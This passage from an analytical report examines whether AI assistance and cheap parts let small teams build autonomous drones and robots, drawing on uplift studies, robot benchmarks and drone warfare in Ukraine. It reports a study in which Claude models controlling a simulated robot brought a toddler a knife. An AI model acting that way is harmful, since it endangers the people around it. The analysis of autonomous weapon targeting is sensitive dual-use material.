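Performance on identical hardware varied widely. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's system from the Abu Dhabi competition, which won podium places in several categories. Its top speed in the main event was 43 km/h, less than half of Delft's. Since the organisers supplied every team with the same machine, spending on parts can't explain the difference.

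Delft's advantage came partly from experience. The laboratory had already won AlphaPilot, and according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), the winning drone's AI began a few years earlier in the agency's Advanced Concepts Team, which wanted neural networks to steer spacecraft. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the drone "a simply trained machine". That is fair if it refers to the small network on board, but it leaves out the years of work that made a small network sufficient.

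The AI Grand Prix, which the American arms company Anduril launched in 2026, comes closer to testing what outsiders can do. It also gives every team the same drone, with one camera and no satellite navigation. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that 3,000 teams entered and 15 got through two rounds of virtual qualifying to a semifinal in California. One was a Czech team made up of two start-up founders, who had worked on video streaming for games, and the sixteen-year-old son of one of them. They finished ninth and qualified for the final.

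The Czech drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and then looked for the next. One team member compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The team wrecked two of its four drones. A Kazakh team flew for speed and crashed into the first gate. The competition is the best evidence here that a handful of people from outside a robotics laboratory can make a drone navigate by itself, though only one team in 200 reached the semifinal.

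### Robot arms and open-weight models

For a long time, robots that handle objects cost more than drones. In 2010 the American company Willow Garage sold its PR2, a two-armed research robot, for $400,000. In 2023 four researchers, Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, published ALOHA, a two-armed system that costs less than $20,000 to assemble from purchased arms and printed parts. A person controls it by moving a second pair of arms by hand, and the robot learns to imitate the recorded movements.

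After about 50 demonstrations of each task, or roughly ten minutes of recorded movement, ALOHA slotted a battery into a remote control in 96 percent of attempts but threaded a Velcro strap in only 20 percent. Cheap hardware was enough for fine work on some tasks, though it was tested in the same laboratory and with the same objects as in the demonstrations.

Prices then fell again. The AI company Hugging Face supports LeRobot, a free software library, and designs for small robot arms that hobbyists can print and assemble for a little over $100 each. These arms are weaker and less precise than ALOHA's. They are useful for learning and for light tasks on a desk, but they don't match a laboratory robot.

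Open-weight models seemed likely to reduce the skill required as well. In February 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence released π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The company had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It estimated that users could adapt the model to a new task with 1 to 20 hours of their own recordings, but warned that it might not work on other people's robots. In June 2025 Hugging Face released SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on recordings that LeRobot users had shared.

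Much of the work behind π0 went into collecting its 10,000 hours of training data. If each hour of data took one hour of a person's work, that is about five years of full-time labour, not counting the time spent writing training code. A user who downloads π0 gets the benefit of this labour for free and adds a few days of their own. As with ArduPilot, the barrier is low for tasks similar to those the developers trained on and rises as tasks become less similar.

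### Where the cheap parts came from

The table gives list prices for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and for small computers that can run AI models. Horowitz notes that other industries paid for much of the research behind small drones, and the same is true of these parts.

| Date | Part | Price |
|---|---|---|
| about 2007 | Velodyne lidar, 64 beams | about $75,000 |
| 2014 | Velodyne lidar, 16 beams | $7,999 |
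| January 2018 | The same 16-beam lidar | $3,999 |
| 2025 | Hesai ATX lidar for cars | under $200 |
| 2015 | Nvidia Jetson TX1 computer kit | $599 |
| March 2019 | Nvidia Jetson Nano kit | $99 |
| December 2024 | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super kit | $249, down from $499 |

Lidar prices fell because of demand from carmakers. The 64-beam sensor that several teams used in DARPA's 2007 race through a mock city was a specialist product. Chinese carmakers now order lidar in such quantities that Hesai can sell it for a few hundred dollars or less. However, these car sensors scan only forwards, while the 64-beam sensor scanned in a full circle, so their prices are not directly comparable. The drop from $7,999 to $3,999 is the only like-for-like comparison.

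The small computers use processors that Nvidia first developed to draw video-game graphics, and that turned out to suit neural networks. Their prices have not fallen steadily, but each dollar buys more computing. Nvidia sold the Jetson TX2, the model used on Agilicious, as a $599 kit in 2017. Foehn and colleagues report that the TX2 performs about 1.33 trillion operations a second and the Nano about 0.47 trillion, so a dollar bought roughly twice as much computing with the Nano in 2019 as with the TX2 in 2017.

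Drone builders have benefited from motion sensors made for games and phones. Jordi Muñoz, who wrote much of the early ArduPilot code, stabilised a toy helicopter with sensors from a Nintendo Wii controller. Phone makers then bought tiny gyroscopes and accelerometers by the hundred million, and a chip that combines them now costs a few dollars. These sensors can keep a drone level, but position estimates based on them alone drift within seconds. At Abu Dhabi, hard turns pushed the accelerometers past the limit of their range and caused several crashes, until the Delft team programmed the drone to use calculated values during those turns instead.

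Small teams can buy parts made for a mass market, but they have no say in whether those parts stay in production. Agilicious could use an off-the-shelf Intel camera that worked out its own position slightly more accurately than the alternative the team tested, but Intel was already discontinuing the camera when the team published.

### What published rebuilds leave out

Researchers rarely publish failed rebuilds, so we can't tell from papers what share of attempts succeed. Contests are better evidence because their organisers count every entrant. No finalist finished the DARPA Grand Challenge in 2004, and five of 23 did in 2005. In the AI Grand Prix, 15 of 3,000 teams reached the semifinal. These rates are still hard to interpret, since many entrants may have barely tried.

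The conditions are also favourable. Gates have a known shape and stay where the organisers put them, and nobody jams the drone or moves a gate to mislead it. Delft's software looks for rectangles, while Bahnam and colleagues point out that a human pilot adapts to a new shape of gate without training. A method that depends on a known object in a known place may not work in a forest or on a street.

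The price of the parts is a poor guide to the total cost because it leaves out labour. According to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by the Prague robotics group MRS about its own entry, the Abu Dhabi organisers called for teams in July 2024 and held the finals nine months later. If Delft's nine members spent half their working time on the race throughout that period, they put in about 40 months of labour. At $6,000 a month, that would cost about $240,000, compared with perhaps a couple of thousand dollars for the parts of one drone. These assumptions are only illustrative, and the estimate leaves out the laboratory's earlier years of racing.

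Some of this work needs to be done only once, because the next team can download Delft's code and start from there. The effort needed to repeat a published result therefore falls faster than the effort needed to achieve a new one. But none of these cases shows an outside team matching the original performance from the published files. The people who got the most out of Agilicious were largely those who wrote it. Thousands of drivers use openpilot without understanding it, but its developers have already adapted it to the drivers' car models.

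## Experiments on whether AI assistance replaces robotics expertise

A team that downloads robot code still needs the skill to make it work on its own robot. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can supply that skill.

One way to test whether AI assistance replaces robotics expertise is an uplift study, which compares people who have a tool with similar people who lack it. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and give one group AI. The uplift is the difference in their results. Chance differences largely cancel out when there are many participants, but with few they can be larger than the effect of the tool. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that such studies increasingly inform decisions about how to deploy and govern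 the most advanced AI models.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an uplift study the company ran in August 2025 with eight of its researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots. The organisers randomly chose four to work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while the other four had only the internet. Each team had an off-the-shelf robot dog and one day to make it fetch a beach ball.

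The teams first steered the dog with the manufacturer's controller to become familiar with it. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog, read data from its camera and lidar, and write a program for steering it to the ball. In the last stage, the dog had to find and fetch the ball by itself, which would have made it an autonomous system.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. The extra task was writing a program to detect the ball. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361.

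Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to it, and some of the advice online is wrong. The unaided team believed a false claim, ruled out the easiest method and had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave the team a hint, so the measured gap between the teams probably understates Claude's help with this step. One member of the unaided team kept working on the lidar until near the end of the day.

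Once connected to the dog, the unaided team was faster at writing the steering program and at working out where the dog was relative to its earlier positions, but its steering program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the other team's streamed live video. The team with Claude nearly solved the positioning task in the same time, but its coordinates were flipped. It then tried a different approach, which failed, before going back to fix the first one.

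The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of which Anthropic considered a distraction. Participants on both teams guessed that the unaided team would do better in a quiz on the software they had all used. A separate randomised trial by Anthropic suggests they could be right. Among 52 mostly junior software engineers given a coding exercise, those who used AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about ideas they had used minutes before, and they did not finish significantly faster. Builders who get a robot working without learning how may be unable to fix it when it breaks, unless the AI can.

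### The same tasks without a human team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic staff checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch: Phase two* that Claude Opus 4.7 connected successfully. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Across three trials, Opus 4.7 took about nine and a half minutes to do the four tasks that had taken the teams 181 and 361 minutes. It wrote about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth as many as the team with Claude, and much of it worked the first time.

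Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot dog behind the ball and line it up to knock the ball home, but it controlled the pushes poorly. The task needs closed-loop control, in which the controller sees where the ball went after each nudge, works out how the last command caused the error, and quickly corrects the next one. People steering by hand could do this after some practice, but neither Opus 4.7 nor the volunteers managed to write a program that did.

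A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers did write a fetching program. Ilie and colleagues don't describe how, but closed-loop control is a basic part of robotics training, so the researcher probably knew how to turn camera images into small, well-timed corrections. Connecting to the dog and fetching the ball also require different kinds of knowledge. Instructions for connecting exist online, mixed in with wrong ones, and a model can find and try them quickly. Knowing how hard to nudge a ball is closer to tacit knowledge, which the volunteers gained through practice. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely write the fetching program too, given more time and supporting software.

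### An AI-written control station for a drone

In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025), an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had several commercial AI models write all the code for a larger piece of software. The program was a control station, which shows a drone on a map and sends it commands such as taking off, flying to a point and returning. It ran on a small computer on the drone, and the pilot used it through a web browser.

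The work took Burke about 100 hours, much of it spent waiting for the AI to answer. He estimates that students in his laboratory spent 2,000 hours over four years writing a similar program, or 20 times as long. This comparison is rough. Burke calculated the students' hours from their course credits, and his itemised figures add up to about 1,800 hours for the students and 114 for himself, a ratio of about 16. The students' program also had a login system and a database intended for managing many drones. Burke had worked on that program, so he knew what to ask for and could judge what he got. His result is evidence that AI saves an expert time, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

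The AI's failures came mostly from the size of the program. The first attempt ended when the conversation reached its maximum length. Later models could process more text, but as the program grew towards 10,000 lines, they failed to account for how a change in one part affected the others. Splitting the code into smaller files introduced many new bugs. Burke fixed errors by pasting the error message back into the model, without reading the code. In one test the drone didn't take off when told to, and in another its position on the map stopped updating.

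Burke tested the final version on the bench, with a simulated drone, and in short flights over an empty field with a radio controller as a backup. He knew of no remaining bugs, but he writes that how to test AI-generated code remains an open problem. Models have since become much better at writing long programs, so his size limit is out of date, but a program that nobody has read still needs testing.

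Burke also kept ArduPilot to hold the drone steady. It has about a million lines of code, and he judged that AI could not yet write a replacement. The robot dog in Project Fetch came with software that kept it balanced. In both cases the AI worked on top of software that other people had already made dependable.

### General-purpose models at the controls

Some newer tests remove part of that ready-made software and let a model control the robot's movements. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the same model could perform well or fail depending on how the researchers connected it to the robot. When models moved a simulated robot arm directly, the best one completed 5.5 percent of its kitchen tasks. No model made a simulated humanoid robot stand up from the floor. Models did much better when they gave instructions to a pretrained controller, a neural network already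 trained to walk or grasp.

The models' slowness was one obstacle to direct control. A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to keep its balance, but the models managed fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model computed its next command. In a real office, every model failed to walk a robot dog around a loop of corridors. On another run, the dog caught its leg in a small bin that the model had detected but classed as out of the way, and dragged it for a couple of metres.

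More recent models are considerably better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten simulated household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
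|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 53.7 | 41 |

The scores are higher than the success counts because they include partial credit, and they average over very uneven results. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

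Tests on real robots show the same rapid improvement from a lower level. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra managed 41.2 percent and became the first model in the test to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several robot benchmarks, now ranks two general-purpose models above every model designed for robots. It finds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

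Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used a drone test to measure both what a model can do once and what it does consistently. Andon had 15 models try to fly an off-the-shelf drone through an office to find and follow a person. It split the job into five parts and set the pass mark at what its own staff had achieved with AI help. In simulation, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed four parts in at least one of ten runs, but only three on average. In a real flight it mistook a wall for a doorway because its map of the office, which the later steps depended on, was wrong. Models' average results trailed their best results by about six months. This is a rough estimate of how long it takes for a model's lucky result to become typical, at least in one office with a slow drone.

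A model that behaves well in conversation may still behave badly when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always gave safe answers in writing. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates should not be expected in a real home.

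### How much the experiments can prove

Project Fetch had only one team on each side. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have come out ahead about half the time. Nobody measured how much two unaided teams would have differed, and one person who happened to know the right way to connect could have saved the unaided team hours. The two-to-one difference in time is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI helps novices in general. The account of the connection problem is more convincing, because it shows how the unaided team lost time, and the same step had stopped Opus 4.1.

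The volunteers also used Claude every day. They knew how to get good results from it, and the four who worked without it lost a tool they relied on. Anthropic expects that people new to AI would show a smaller difference. The volunteers were researchers and engineers at an AI company, so they were novices only in robotics.

Anthropic sells Claude and also studies its dangers, so it has two reasons to find the model capable. But its staff also published the failures, and Andon Labs ran the drone test without giving Anthropic access to the test. Artificial Analysis and XDOF, which don't make the models they tested, also found fast progress and poor results on delicate handling. Company demonstrations deserve more caution. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee got GPT-6 Astra to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot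 arm. The painting was very good, but it took five iterations, and a single picture can't show how often the method works.

A much larger uplift study from the same summer, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found no uplift. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five hands-on tasks over eight weeks, some with AI and the internet and the rest with the internet only. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models advise more accurately. Wrong advice may also waste less time in robot programming, where an error message often appears within seconds, than in laboratory work. That would partly explain why AI helped so much more in Project Fetch, but nobody has tested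 it.

The later robot tests have no human participants and measure what a model can do alone. This makes them more useful for predicting where the technology is going, but they don't show how much a particular novice gains, because a person can help a model that is stuck or, as with the flipped coordinates, lead the work astray.

### Skill and time, and the barriers left over

In these experiments, AI lowered the skill needed to connect and program existing parts, and cut the time for some tasks from hours to minutes. It may also reduce the need for organisation in small projects, since one researcher with a laptop replaced a team of four. But AI did not help anyone build a robot. Most of the tests used finished products or simulations of them. Burke's drone was a custom build, but he used AI only to write its control software. None of the experiments measured whether AI helps people obtain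 parts or keep hundreds of machines working against an opponent who adapts.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) finds a similar limit for military drones. In simulation, models wrote flight software that previously required scarce specialists, although none consistently solved the hardest settings. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, and says nothing can substitute for testing on real hardware. MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes an attempt to study the harder problem of building hardware, in which undergraduates used AI to design and build jet engines.

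People who rely on AI assistance now also need the AI company's permission, because the company can refuse to help. Anthropic has added automated filters to Claude to block weapons work. Such filters don't cover open-weight models. The Chinese open-weight models that Anthropic tested were behind the best closed models but still capable enough to cause concern.

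## Evidence from drones used in the war in Ukraine

The races and experiments described so far had no opponent trying to make the machines fail. In Ukraine, both armies jam and shoot down each other's drones and disguise their vehicles, so a design that keeps working there has passed a harder test. But most of the people who report the results are soldiers, officials and manufacturers who want their side to look strong or their product to sell, and outsiders can check only some of what they report.

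### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries and launched close to the runways. The drones ran ArduPilot, the free autopilot that Chris Anderson started as a hobby. 404 Media names Belaya, Olenya and Ivanovo among the targets, all hundreds of miles from Ukraine.

Ukraine said that the drones had hit 41 aircraft. A few days later, two American officials told Reuters that up to 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Analysts who counted wrecks in satellite images found roughly a dozen. Satellite images can miss shrapnel damage to a bomber that still looks whole, so more aircraft may be out of service than the wreck count suggests. 404 Media reported that the attack wiped out a third of Russia's long-range bombers, which fits Ukraine's count if Russia had about 120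 of them. With the same fleet size, the American estimate implies that the drones destroyed about 8 percent.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator. If no two drones hit the same aircraft, about one drone in three hit an aircraft by Ukraine's count and one in six by the American count. Either rate made the attack worthwhile, because each drone cost a tiny fraction of the price of a bomber and Russia no longer builds most of the types of aircraft it lost.

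A hobbyist could obtain and use the drones and their software, but could not have carried out the operation. The SBU says it prepared for more than a year. It had to move drones and lorries across a hostile border, learn where the bombers were parked, coordinate more than a hundred operators and get its people out. Free software reduced the technical skill required, but not the organisation. The attack is also weak evidence about autonomy, because the autopilot kept the drones steady and on course while people chose the targets.

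### What terminal guidance is said to achieve

Frontline operators told CSIS for its March 2025 study that most missions with cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. Video from the drone can arrive seconds late, hills and buildings block the radio signal, and a jammer near the target often cuts the link just before impact. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere too.

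Terminal guidance software lets a drone get past jammers near its target, because the pilot can lock on from outside their range. CSIS reports that drones with this software hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it, and that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures are easy to check against each other, because if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of drones per hit is 1/p.

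| Drone | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand, typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Steered by hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

Using eight or nine drones per target implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, near the bottom of the range for a typical pilot. Using one or two fits the rate with guidance well. But CSIS also writes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right only for a pilot who already succeeds 20 percent of the time. The software helps weak pilots most. A pilot who starts at 10 percent would improve seven- or eightfold, while a highly skilled one would improve 1.4- to 2.7-fold.

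The numbers came from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and drone makers, and some of those makers sell the software. CSIS notes that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the figures were invented, but people in a small industry may be repeating the same estimate. Nobody has published a controlled comparison in which the same units fly drones with and without the software against similar targets in the same weeks.

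Several things could inflate the reported improvement. Commanders may give new equipment to their best units, or use it on clear days against large vehicles, which the software follows most easily. The success rate also depends on which attempts units count. If jamming or bad weather brings down 40 percent of drones before the pilot can lock on, even perfect guidance cannot raise the success rate above 60 percent of all launches. A rate of 70 to 80 percent therefore means either that few drones are lost on the way or that units count only the drones that got close enough to lock on.

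A hit is also an imprecise measure. Operators expect the drone to arrive within what they call a "reasonable impact radius". VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, reliably reaches a tank but may miss its weak points, so it may disable the tank without destroying it.

The Ukrainian army could justify buying the software without precise figures. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. If a $400 drone succeeds 15 percent of the time, one hit costs about $2,670 on average. Adding a $100 module raises the drone's price to $500 but lowers the cost per hit if the success rate rises above 19 percent. At 30 percent, far below the reported rate, a hit would cost about $1,670.

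Even so, few drones had the software at the time. CSIS counted 10,000 drones with AI features among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, or about 0.5 percent. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study and once advised the Ukrainian government, said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report from that January, describes growing use of drones that complete the final stage themselves. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, told Resilience Media that he wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones. Neither report gives the share of drones in use that have these features.

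### Free models and closed data

According to Breaking Defense, most of the algorithms behind Ukraine's terminal guidance come from free models. A typical free model is trained to recognise a lorry from photographs taken from the ground in daylight. But in drone footage the lorry appears from above, as a few dozen pixels and perhaps under a net, so developers retrained the models on footage from the war.

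A group of volunteers called Avengers, now part of the defence ministry, began this work in 2022. They first collected and labelled video from fixed cameras along main roads and used it to train models to follow Russian columns. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the front settled, little was left to see on those roads. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which the camera angle, image sharpness and size of objects kept changing.

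The volunteers then wrote common rules for labelling, so that many people could contribute to one large military dataset. They also set aside images for testing. The test images for one type of tank, for example, include different paint colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone netting, so a model that has only memorised its training pictures will do badly on them. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of camera or drone, were much more accurate than one large model. Breaking Defense reports that developers often train for one sector of the front, because a static sector full of trenches looks very different from one where infantry cross open fields.

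None of this footage is open to the public. Ukraine lets approved companies train their models on selected parts of it, but only on government computers, and the companies take away the finished model in encrypted form. A small team elsewhere can download the same starting model in minutes, but not the footage that made it useful. The remaining barrier for that team is mostly getting the Ukrainian government's permission. According to Isreal Headline News (2026), an aggregator that summarises a New York Times article, Fedorov was opening the archive to allied companies in return for access to their AI models.

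The barrier is not complete, though. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that it trained its software on publicly available images, and that the software can recognise infantry, civilian cars, trucks, tanks and artillery and lock on from a kilometre away. CSIS published no independent test of the product. Fitting the software to each new type of drone still takes between several weeks and a month, so making the parts work together still requires skill.

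Terminal guidance can also work without object recognition. Once a person has chosen the target, the software only has to follow the same patch of the image, which requires no labelled pictures of tanks. Private battlefield data matter much more at the next step of autonomy, where the machine must identify objects itself.

In early 2025, a drone could already combine one chip that recognises targets with another that flies it to them, Bondar told Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Ukraine's armed forces did not let the drone strike on its own because the software raised too many false alarms. In one case, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the episode persuaded the people involved to leave the final decision to a human. Bondar said the reason was safety more than ethics, so the policy could change once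 the error rate falls.

### The V2U

In 2025 CSIS wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. A year later, its *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) said that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Bondar used public sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists.

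Much of Bondar's inference depends on the lack of a modem in later V2Us. The drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile phone networks, through which an operator could reach them, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. The later drones had a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer mounted on a Chinese circuit board and powerful enough to analyse video in flight. The drone reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely downloadable object-recognition model. Its motors and batteries were also commercial products, and Bondar calls the aircraft relatively crude.

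The case also rests on the drones' behaviour. In one reported incident in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after coming upon a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and acted together. But drones intercepted in the two months after the incident still carried modems, so an operator may have been able to redirect the seven.

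Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings and so keep formation without radio, though she writes that this cannot be confirmed. Observers on the ground can see that drones fly together, but drones with the same stored route would also do so.

Her report gives good reason to be careful with manufacturers' claims of autonomy. ZALA Aero, a Russian company, advertised AI guidance on its Lancet drone and said it had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video of one such attack told CSIS that the drone's movements looked like those of a drone flown by a human pilot. Another company, Kronshtadt, promoted drone swarms from 2021 onwards, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used them in the war. The claim about the V2U is better supported because it comes from Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted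 drones, not from a company's advertising.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Molniya, a second Russian drone, fits the claim about small teams better. Volunteers and civilian engineers designed it in garage workshops, using foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and it reportedly cost about $300 at first. The Russian state then paid to produce it in quantity. Its usual guidance is at step 3 of the autonomy scale, because an operator picks a moving object and the software follows it without identifying it.

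In the summer of 2026 Ukrainian investigators began finding Molniyas that carried only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* ("This is a bad sign", 2026) reported on 1 July that one had attacked an important site. Its source, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that the same arrangement had already appeared in the V2U.

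Five days later a Molniya killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives the account of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. It crashed into a wall and exploded before it got there. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

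Investigators reached their conclusion by combining several findings, and each of them alone has another possible explanation.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna on the drones, and no radio signals from the group of about six | Nobody steered them in flight | They could have flown to stored coordinates |
| Nvidia computer on board | The drone could analyse images as it flew | It may have used the computer only to navigate |
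| Stored pictures of the terrain | It found its way by comparing them with the view below | Whether it also chose what to hit |
| Code for recognising objects such as propane tanks | Its makers meant it to pick such objects out | Whether the code worked, or ran on that flight |

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) explains that the V2U used its Nvidia computer to match the ground below with stored images when satellite navigation failed. The article therefore goes too far when it argues that a drone following stored coordinates would have no use for the computer. The decisive evidence is the recognition code, which investigators could read because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Ukraine encrypts its own software to prevent this.

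Outsiders have confirmed less than the headlines suggest. Reporters photographed computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The company says it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers stock them widely for a few hundred dollars each. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials are the only source for what the code contained and for the link between the fatal drone and the others.

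Those officials may well be right, and they examined far more material than they showed to reporters. But they have an interest in attracting the world's attention, and Ukraine was also testing similar weapons. According to Meduza, Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were trying out systems in Crimea that select their own targets. An analysis by a laboratory outside Ukraine would settle much of the doubt about the code.

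Even if every finding is correct, the drone had only part of step 4, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose an object there. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in simulation to follow certain objects. Compared with ordinary terminal guidance, it removed the pilot's last look at the target, when someone might have noticed people sheltering nearby.

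The unconfirmed Ukrainian test of 2024 would have gone further, because the drones were to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report. Small Wars Journal places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Bondar told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting software. The two claims are compatible because one concerns soldiers and the other civilians.

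Neither event shows how often such drones work. Kramer reports that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested exploded on impact and others did not. Investigators can best study the drones that failed to explode, so wreckage gives a biased sample of performance. According to DroneXL, the city's acting mayor said that Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, but she did not say how many of those drones chose their own targets. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes that Russia is looking for the system's mistakes so that it can correct them. If so, these were trials of a prototype.

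### Pilots and fibre-optic cables

Most drones in the war still have a person in control of the attack. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that machine vision had until then been used on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Some operations that look autonomous are remotely controlled. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces near Lyptsi attacked with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS describes the attack as the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines remotely.

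Ukraine's long-range drones are more automatic and depend on a large organisation. The Lyutyi, reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies part of its route by itself and navigates by comparing the ground with stored images when jammers block satellite navigation. CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual. A typical route for such drones has more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences. One operator told CSIS that before each mission, analysts he has never met send him a plan of 15 to 20 pages covering air defences, satellite pictures and radar data minute by minute.

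Many units, first Russian and then Ukrainian, got around jamming without AI by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. The pilot gets a clear picture right up to impact, and there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam or detect. The cable is an off-the-shelf product of the telephone and internet industry, but the drone is at step 1, under remote control.

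Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, reduces what the drone can carry and shortens its flight. It can also snag or break. A small computer running software weighs much less, which is one reason the Molniya's designers chose that approach.

| Answer to jamming | Who picks the target | What it demands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The pilot | A spool of cable and a skilled pilot | Weight and limited range |
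| Terminal guidance | The pilot | A cheap computer and tracking software | The pilot needs a working radio link until lock-on |
| Target selection on board | The software | A stronger computer and many labelled images | Nobody can correct a mistake in flight |

An autonomous weapon must beat alternatives such as the cable to gain what RUSI's researchers call an adoption advantage. The cable's popularity suggests that many units wanted a drone that could not be jammed and cared little whether it was autonomous. Terminal guidance still has the advantage for unskilled pilots and distant targets, but an attacker with one good pilot and a target a few kilometres away may do better with a cable than with any of the software described here.

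## Evidence from armed groups and lone attackers

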